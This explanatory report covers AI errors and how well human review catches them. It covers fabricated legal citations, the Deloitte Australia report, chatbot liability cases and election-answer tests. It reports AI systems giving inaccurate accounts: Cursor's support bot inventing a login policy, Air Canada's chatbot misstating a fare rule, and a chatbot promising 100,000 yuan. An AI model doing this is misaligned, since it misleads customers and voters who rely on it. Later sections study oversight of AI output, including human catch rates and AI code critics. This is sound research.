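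Most of the people in these cases seem not to have checked at all. Separately, experiments show that reviewers miss errors even when they are looking for them. An invented citation looks real because it has a plausible case name, court and date. Its source may also seem trustworthy. A senior British prosecutor cited an invented case that reportedly came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which even specialist legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering produced false material 17 to 33% of the time.

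Company policy does not ensure that anyone checks. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that the quotations in his filing did not exist, he only deleted the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. An Oregon judge called it a cover-up when other lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* reports that lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected document that contained more invented cases.

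A lookup shows only that a case exists. Someone has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument, and use a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated each ruling, to see whether a later court overturned it. Hicks cites recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on rulings that courts had set aside, or conceded points that the client did not need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice a needless concession. If invented cases keep becoming rarer as models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors will be of these kinds, which take more work to find.

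### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system behind automated welfare penalties was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published Deloitte's 237-page report in July 2025.

Emails and letters that DEWR later released show the errors in the report. Six footnotes cited a non-existent book attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, and another cited a second non-existent book attributed to her. A journal article attributed to a different academic was apparently invented too. The report also misspelled a judge's name and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

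Three days before Deloitte delivered the final report, a department official sent the firm a list of "formatting issues" that included broken web links in 11 footnotes. The invented books had no links to test, so this kind of check could easily miss them.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors because he knew Crawford's work. The title of a book attributed to her was outside her field, and he concluded that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He alerted the media, and the department received a journalist's questions seven weeks after the date on the report. Many readers who didn't know Crawford's work could have read the same page without noticing anything wrong.

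Deloitte first told the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about the invented quotation, which was in the main text. Deloitte's first list of corrections also replaced all six citations of the invented book with the same real book chapter, without page numbers, although the original citations had pointed to several pages in support of different statements. Deloitte kept the claims and found a source for them afterwards, much as lawyers in the court filings removed the invented case and kept the argument.

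Deloitte then reviewed the report more fully under its own chief risk officer. The revised version, published in October, had new footnotes and a rewritten summary of the court case. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) counts more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes to sources that did not exist. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may well be true, since the report was mainly about an IT system, but Deloitte was assessing its own work.

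The department got back the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract's value. It had approved certain AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had also used generative AI to complete citations and summarise the court case. Deloitte acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that nobody had told it about this use. In its letter with the revised report, Deloitte described a new disclosure about the approved work on code but mentioned none about the citations.

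In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Wingate gave much the same explanation for his order. Both organisations had a review process, but neither draft went through it, so the quality of the reviewers made little difference.

### How much internal work do people check?

The overall catch rate is the share of outputs that people review, multiplied by the share of errors they catch in those outputs. If reviewers see 20% of outputs and catch 60% of the errors in them, the overall catch rate is 12%.

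In a McKinsey survey reported by Accounting Today, 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees review all AI-generated content before use. About as many said employees check 20% or less of it. These are respondents' impressions of what their colleagues do, and a "review" could be anything from a quick read to checking every source. The survey therefore gives a rough idea of how much content people look at, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

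Exploding Topics, a company that analyses trends, found that only 8% of people regularly verify information from AI. That figure covers AI information in general, so it may not apply to work that someone has to sign. Accounting Today gives no date or sample size for either survey.

Surveys may also miss AI use that employees keep to themselves. The accounting firm EisnerAmper found that 22.4% of professionals ask permission before using AI and 21.7% do not. Wood expects most mistakes to come from such unapproved use. A manager who thinks a colleague wrote a report herself will probably look for the mistakes that colleague tends to make, which are unlikely to include an invented book.

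None of these figures covers the time colleagues spend fixing errors, though courts sometimes order payment for such work. A federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. That is 13 times the median payment in Vaquill's count, and fee disputes probably involve more work than an ordinary correction.

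In the Deloitte case, department staff marked each reference as accurate or in need of review, although the department had paid Deloitte to get them right. When colleagues do this work inside a company, nobody is billed for it. If someone saves ten minutes by skipping a check, the colleague who finds the error may lose an afternoon, but a company that measures only how fast people produce drafts will record a gain.

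## What happens when AI answers customers or the public directly?

When a company's AI system answers customers itself, no colleague is there to spot a mistake first. The answer goes out as soon as the system generates it, and the customer is the only person who can check it in time. (AI-drafted replies to patients are safer in this respect if a doctor reviews them before sending.)

Customers usually ask about things they don't know, so they can only check the answer against the rest of the company's website. The company may not look at the conversation until someone complains.

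Complaints reveal some errors much better than others. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly tells 100 customers that they can return opened headphones, and wrongly tells another 100 that they can't. The first group tries to return them, and staff discover the error within days. The second group keeps headphones they don't want, and the shop may never hear about it. Court cases therefore probably over-represent errors in the customer's favour.

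### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case of that kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people who have had a death in the family.

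The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask about the discount. A representative quoted about C$380 per flight, but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming the discount after travelling.

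Moffatt booked the outward flight for C$794.98 and, five days later, the return for C$845.38, then applied for the refund on 17 November. After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. On 8 February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline still could not agree on a refund.

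Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers said it had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada's third defence relied on its contract terms and failed because the airline never supplied them.

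Moffatt won on the ground of *negligent misrepresentation*, which requires that a business owed the customer a duty of care, carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and caused a loss to a customer who reasonably relied on it. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. He awarded the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges, which he put at C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers wrote C$1,630.36, so the award seems to be C$10 too low.)

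Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so an employee may well have written the misleading answer in advance. The customer would have had the same problem whether an employee wrote the answer or an AI model generated it.

### Cursor's invented login policy

In 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. Fortune reported that customers who asked why got an email from "Sam", an AI system, which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new policy. No such policy existed. According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

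The customers could not easily have caught this error, because a one-device rule would have caused the logouts they were seeing. According to Fanatical Futurist (2025), the actual cause was a change meant to make login sessions more secure.

The answer spread after a user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, and people reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, though nobody has published a count. The posts also alerted the company to the mistake. Co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy. The company refunded the user and started labelling AI replies to support emails. Customers who had cancelled would have had to see the correction and decide to resubscribe.

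### Withdrawing a statement and undoing reliance

When a company corrects a false statement made by its chatbot, it protects future customers. If a customer has already relied on the statement, for example by buying a ticket or cancelling a subscription, the company also has to return them to where they would otherwise have been or pay for the difference.

A chatbot's error is easiest to undo before the business has delivered anything. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a chatbot that issued a discount code without permission. A customer paid a deposit on a large order and entered the code in the comments. The owner explained that the code was not valid, cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, which returned both sides roughly to where they had started. Moffatt had already flown, so the airline could not undo the sale in the same way. If a chatbot reveals a customer's private details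 to a stranger, a later correction cannot undo the disclosure.

Courts use different remedies for these two problems. Moffatt received compensation for relying on a false answer, while two recent German rulings ordered a business to stop making false statements.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the first, from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. A consumer organisation sued a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot had allegedly called its two doctors "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery". The court held the doctors, who manage the company, responsible for what the chatbot claimed, regardless of the data behind it. Like Rivers, it rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. It also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

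The second concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reports that a Munich court issued an interim injunction on 28 May 2026, after an overview falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams. According to PPC Land, the court denied Google the protection that ordinary search results have in Germany because the overviews were worded differently from their sources, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and ASIS International reports that Google plans to appeal.

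In the Munich case, the false answer harmed the publisher rather than the searchers who read it. A searcher who believed it might buy magazines elsewhere without ever learning that it was false. The publisher could recognise the falsehood at once, but only if it happened to see the overview. It had no way of knowing how many searchers had already seen it, and an injunction does not recover the sales already lost.

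By contrast, a Chinese court of first instance rejected a different kind of claim, based on a chatbot's promise to pay. City News Service reports that a user called Liang challenged a chatbot's wrong answer, and the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he did, for 9,999 yuan. The court ruled that an AI lacks the legal capacity to express intent, so its output could not be a binding offer.

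This can be reconciled with *Moffatt*. Rivers found that the airline had been careless about the information on its own website, and did not enforce a promise by its chatbot. Liang sued the developer of an AI platform, partly for the money that its chatbot had offered.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, since a company is bound by contracts that its human agents sign in its name. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the existing doctrine of *apparent authority*, under which what matters is what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, not what it was actually allowed to do. Under that test, customers should be fairly safe relying on a refund rule from an airline's official chatbot, but not on a chatbot's offer to pay 100,000 yuan for its own mistake.

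DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable (liable even if they were careful) for what their chatbots tell customers. *Moffatt* is weak support for this, because the tribunal found Air Canada careless and the airline offered almost no evidence that it had taken care. A company that could show thorough testing might do better. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar American ruling, but a California law passed in 2025 stops defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

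### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good paid the firm Dewey Digital to test seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers asked common questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The questions covered voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

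In an October sample of AI answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated facts, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's, according to Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner. If all seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. A voter's risk therefore depended on which product she used, so the overall figure doesn't show the risk a typical voter faced. The test counted wrong answers rather than lost votes, and some voters will have checked elsewhere.

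In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the non-profit that ran the test says it got comparable results on the web version. Even if Anthropic is right, customers of other businesses that build products on developer interfaces might get the less protected answers.

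A wrong answer about voting is easy to correct until the deadline passes. Suppose a state's registration deadline is 5 October, a chatbot gives it as 19 October, and a voter plans to register on the 15th. If she sees the right date by the 5th, she can still register in time. If she sees it on the 6th, she can't vote unless the state allows late registration. All the harm occurs when the deadline passes, whereas in a simple loss formula it builds up hour by hour.

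Air Canada could repair the harm to Moffatt by paying the refund its chatbot had wrongly promised, but an AI company can't extend a state's registration deadline for people its chatbot misinformed.

On Election Day in 2026, many people asked Claude about elections or voting when little time was left to correct a wrong answer. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), these topics made up more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai that day. Someone given the wrong polling place that afternoon would have had only a few hours to find out before polls closed.

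### Prices, refund rules and safety advice

In 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot offered a customer named Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for a used X3, which was the amount Giacomelli still owed on the car. A sales manager told CBC News that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the debt as the dealership's offer. The dealership withdrew the offer before Giacomelli had accepted it, but reinstated it after CBC News got in touch. The Drive puts the extra cost to the dealership at about $5,000.

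The table compares this wrong price with Air Canada's wrong refund rule and an invented case in which a manufacturer's chatbot wrongly tells customers it is safe to use a gas patio heater in a closed garage.

| Wrong answer | Reach | Time to discovery | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for a used car | One customer | Short: staff withdrew the offer before the customer accepted | The dealership |
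| Refund rule | Anyone who asks, until the company corrects it | Up to 89 days, when the airline admitted the error | The customer first, then the airline |
| Heater safety (invented) | Anyone who asks, and anyone else in the garage | Perhaps not until someone is poisoned | The injured person, even if the manufacturer later pays compensation |

A company tends to discover a wrong price quickly because it has to pay the money itself, and a wrong refund rule when a customer claims the refund. The manufacturer learns of the chatbot's error about the heater only if someone reports an injury, and a family might not connect the injury with the chatbot. The most harmful of these errors could therefore also take the longest to discover.

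### How well do the usual safeguards work?

The easiest safeguard to add is a disclaimer. Anthropic's update on its election safeguards, for example, warns that Claude can make mistakes and encourages people to verify anything important through official sources. A warning may not protect a company in court. The Munich court found Google's advice to check the information independently insufficient, and Air Canada was held responsible despite linking to the correct page. Those rulings settle who is responsible, but they don't show whether warnings make people check. If Exploding Topics is roughly right that only 8% of people regularly verify information from AI, a disclaimer will leave most errors uncorrected.

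A company can instead limit answers to approved text or official data. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT was using voting information for the US midterms from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles it with state and local officials and monitors changes. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) describes a similar plan, and Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* announced one for Google's AI products.

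This should help with outdated dates, because someone is responsible for keeping the data current. But the companies introduced these measures around October, the month of the sample, so we can't tell from the test how much they helped. A simpler approach is to send voters to an official website, but the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI did so less than half the time. Approved text can also be wrong. If an employee did write Air Canada's misleading answer, restricting the chatbot to approved answers would not have prevented the error.

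Handing a question over to staff restores the missing human check. Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) reports that the dealership now leaves such purchases to people. That makes sense for a few large transactions, although the dealership's problem began with a person's mistake. Moffatt spoke to an employee on the same day the chatbot answered him, but the error went uncorrected. An employee is more likely to correct an error if they can see what the chatbot told the customer.

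Declining to answer also has a drawback, because voters who are spared a wrong date may still not find the right one. In the voting test, 32% of questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Once a customer has relied on a wrong answer, the company can honour it. This works well for prices and refunds, where the loss is a sum of money and few people are affected. It gets more expensive as more customers are affected, and 1,000 customers in Moffatt's position would have cost Air Canada about C$650,000. A company that pays for its chatbot's mistakes also has a reason to test the chatbot. But BMW Toronto paid only after a journalist called, and Air Canada only after a tribunal ordered it to. Customers who give up after the first refusal bear the loss.

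## How many AI errors do human reviewers catch?

Having someone read an AI system's answers before customers see them adds a check that a chatbot lacks. The value of that check depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches, which is often low. In four recent studies, of doctors, teaching experts and a scientist working with AI agents, people caught between 12% and 44% of the AI's errors.

### Doctors checking AI replies to patients

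Many American doctors now answer patients' online messages by editing AI-written drafts. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox of 18 messages, each with a draft reply. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

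In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 doctors caught about one-third of the faulty drafts on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and the ketoacidosis by 15. Only one doctor dealt with all four errors. In the invented expected-loss example used earlier, where 2% of outputs are wrong and a review costs $3, lowering the catch rate from 60% to one-third would raise the break-even loss from $250 to $450.

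Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine) sent each faulty draft unedited, and at least four others edited the draft but left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't prove that a doctor reviewed the draft carefully. Among the doctors, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

This was a small simulation, and doctors may take more care when a real child is ill. Every message also came with a draft, so the study can't show how often the same doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis without one. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Errors are probably much rarer in a working inbox, and rare errors tend to be harder to catch.

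### When the AI is right more often than the reviewer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered 16 questions. For each one, they first chose an answer alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. They judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and then gave a final answer.

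Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's, and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The effect looks quite different once the decisions are separated by whether CORA was right, which the study's counts make possible:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
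| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

In the cases CORA got wrong, the physicians had the right answer more than half the time before they saw CORA's answer and about a third of the time afterward. The second figure is close to the catch rate in Biro's experiment.

The citations seem to have made a large difference. Among the 48 cases where CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the citations supported CORA. When at least one citation seemed to support it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). The groups are small, but the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance alone. A more serious problem is that the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who were already half persuaded by the answer may have read the citations more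 generously, so the citations may not have caused them to change their minds.

CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that is now well behind the best ones. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly in the same paper's benchmark tests. A stronger model would give physicians fewer wrong answers, but we don't know how often they would reject the remaining ones.

Review also made CORA's results worse. If the physicians had accepted every answer, they would have been right in 87.5% of decisions instead of 82.6%. They removed 31 of CORA's errors and added 67 new ones, nearly all by keeping their own wrong answer after CORA had offered the right one. This count treats every error as equally bad. If the errors that the physicians stopped would have done more than about twice as much harm, on average, as the ones they added, their review would still have reduced the total harm. An exam question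 also states all the relevant facts, while a doctor with a real patient may know something that the AI does not. (None of these experiments measured what happened to patients, which takes clinical trials.)

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI fact checker from Google DeepMind with people recruited online, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. Giving people the final say on every sentence would therefore have made the results worse.

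But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. People's majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using people's judgements for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, removing about 30 errors. Five or six people rated each sentence, so it took roughly 50 ratings to remove each error, which would be too expensive for many uses.

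### Catch rates in other kinds of work

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored educational videos and then saw an AI system's scores for the same videos. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, leaving 26 errors that a viewer could verify from the video. The raters caught 44% of these errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound scores.

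Conditions favoured the raters, who had already watched and scored each video and had been warned that the AI could be wrong. But teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, so some raters may have seen a planted score as a defensible opinion, which is less likely with an error such as a wrong drug name.

People can catch an even smaller share when they supervise several AI agents at once. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who made and who caught each error in three experiments run by a scientist with a team of agents. The human caught 12% of the specialised agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These shares are low partly because the agents caught many errors themselves. The count also excludes errors that nobody noticed.

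The human's contribution can be important even when its share is low. At one point the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one kind of structure in the sample and away from another, which led the agents to find and correct a bias in how they chose what to measure. Left uncorrected, the bias could have affected every later measurement, so this catch may have mattered more than many small corrections.

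### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems the machine did not flag (errors of omission), according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Chanda's physicians made errors of commission when they gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias varies in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so no single catch rate applies everywhere.

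Whether reviewers see the AI's draft before forming their own view also affects how many errors they catch. A doctor who reads a patient's message without a draft has to work out what could be wrong with the patient. If she reads it alongside a draft, she can ask the easier question of whether the draft sounds reasonable, and a fluent draft usually does. Psychologists call this pull towards the first answer one sees *anchoring*.

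Rejecting an AI's output also tends to take more work than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants had to supply the right figure for each error they reported, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked automation, and attitude towards AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors.

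Approving a draft at work usually takes one click while correcting it takes minutes, an imbalance also present in Beck's harder condition. Time pressure probably makes the problem worse, since Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

A missing question is harder to notice than a misspelled drug name, because the reviewer must first work out what the draft should have asked. In an example from Dartmouth College researchers, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet. Her doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously false, so a doctor who checked only whether each sentence was true could have sent it.

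*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts that doctors are unlikely to notice a finding that an AI has left out, because they trust the AI to have looked. This is plausible, but the paper did not test it on doctors. In Biro's experiment, only slightly more doctors missed the overlooked ketoacidosis than missed the other errors, including the misspelled drug name. Visible errors were therefore not much easier to catch, though the experiment used only four errors, too few to show which kind is harder.

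**Rare errors.** People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search images of cluttered objects for a tool, a task similar to screening luggage at an airport. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many images without a target, people give up the search sooner.

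People who check AI outputs that are nearly always right could also miss more of the errors. Biro and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results, since most of their drafts were correct. If the effect carries over, the catch rates above are too optimistic for most real systems, which are wrong less often than Biro's drafts (22%) or CORA's decisions (12.5%). In Wolfe's experiment the share of targets found fell from 93% to 70%, a much smaller drop than the one from 60% to 10% in the invented example of a better model causing more harm. But Wolfe's volunteers did not have a machine marking images as clear, so the drop might be larger for people checking AI outputs.

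Most experiments are also too short to show how reviewers change with practice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. A catch rate from a single session can't show whether reviewers will learn a system's typical mistakes over several months and catch more of them, or stop checking, as can happen to people who approve an agent's actions all day.

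### What checking costs

Reviewers can usually catch more errors by reading more slowly, but this uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 seconds was 7% of the response time, a reply took nearly five minutes. A doctor who spent an extra half-minute comparing the draft with the patient's records would have saved no time.

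Other studies found no time savings. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one trial of 10,679 replies, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, replied no faster and sent longer messages. In three hospital pilots, staff initially used only 12 to 20% of the drafts. One of these pilots found no change in working time, but staff reported less exhaustion, so drafts may have benefits other than saving time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them.

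In 2026, the Dartmouth press release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* said that doctors may spend more time editing AI replies than they would need to write their own, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist who worked on the study, warned against leaving doctors "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes".

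*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a clinician would have to add to or delete from an AI draft to turn it into a reply that a clinician had written. It does not measure anyone's time. Clinicians wrote all 146,000 replies in the data, and the hospital system did not allow the researchers' models to draft replies to live messages. The researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations for training. They built their tests from the rest and from 100 partly synthetic messages that they could safely give to commercial models.

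By this measure, drafts from the best models would reduce a clinician's edits by 25 to 26%, while drafts written by another clinician would reduce them by only 24%. A large part of the editing therefore comes from differences between doctors rather than from AI errors. A doctor who deletes a correct sentence because she would have worded it differently spends time without making the patient safer.

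Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guessed that AI drafts would help substantially only once doctors had to edit less than 30% of the content. By the paper's measure, even the best models leave doctors about 75% of the work. Burdick also said that doctors he works with save about a quarter of their time on short messages, so the benefit may depend on the message. The researchers plan to measure actual editing time.

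### Can reviewers do better?

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance on AI. It does not eliminate over-reliance, however. Chanda's physicians all answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA disagreed. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification and then received advice from an AI. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on its advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so 3.9% of the time. Everyone in these two experiments answered first, so the results don't show how much worse people would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first.

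This remedy also depends on the reviewer being able to do the task. In the 44 decisions where both CORA and the physician started with a wrong answer, the physician never ended up with the right one. A reviewer who works out her own answer each time also does most of the work the AI was meant to replace. That may be worthwhile for a few high-stakes decisions a day, but hardly for hundreds of routine messages.

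Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of an AI assistant with people who were checking facts. Versions that displayed the AI's verdict and confidence led people to rely too much on the AI. A version that showed only search results and relevant quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. With this version, the combined accuracy of the AI and the human checkers rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

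CORA also showed its sources, but alongside its answer. Evidence may be safer when readers have to draw their own conclusion from it, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. As the fact checkers in Jain's study gained experience, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that steered them most strongly towards the AI's answer made them less accurate.

Labelling something as AI-generated may make people look at it for longer without making them check it more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but some passages were falsely labelled as AI-generated. The participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The researchers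 had put faults in the code but did not measure how many the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

Planting errors lets a company measure its reviewers' catch rate, and might also raise that rate by making errors less rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the company adds 100 outputs with planted errors, so that about one output in ten is wrong. If reviewers behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, they would catch 8.4 of the 10 real errors instead of 7. At $3 per review, reviewing the 100 extra outputs would cost $300, or about $214 for each additional real error caught.

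That estimate is optimistic because it applies results from searching images to reading text and leaves out the work of inventing the errors. The company also needs a reliable way to remove any planted error that its reviewers miss, or a patient could receive false advice because of the test.

Beck's results suggest an easier change: letting reviewers report an error without having to fix it on the spot. Someone still has to correct it, but that can be a different person. Choosing sceptical reviewers might also help, although very sceptical ones could reject more correct answers.

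A second AI can check the first one's output without getting bored, and it costs far less than a person. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that AI critics caught many more deliberately inserted programming errors than paid human reviewers did, even though the humans typically spent 50 minutes on each task. These reviewers were not the best available, and some lacked knowledge of the subject.

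More recent results depend heavily on which errors the checker faces. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted about 1% of programs with planted bugs, but they also rejected 14 to 16% of correct programs, depending on their instructions. If 20 programs in 1,000 had bugs, such a reviewer would catch nearly all of them but also reject roughly 140 to 160 correct programs, so someone would have to look into seven or eight correct programs for every faulty one.

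Subtler errors are much harder to catch. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes written by AI agents. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The models accepted 65 to 78% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45 to 51% at high effort. They rejected correct changes in about 9% of reviews.

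The true catch rate may be somewhat higher. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting them could have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool for AI code review, though the results do little to promote it.

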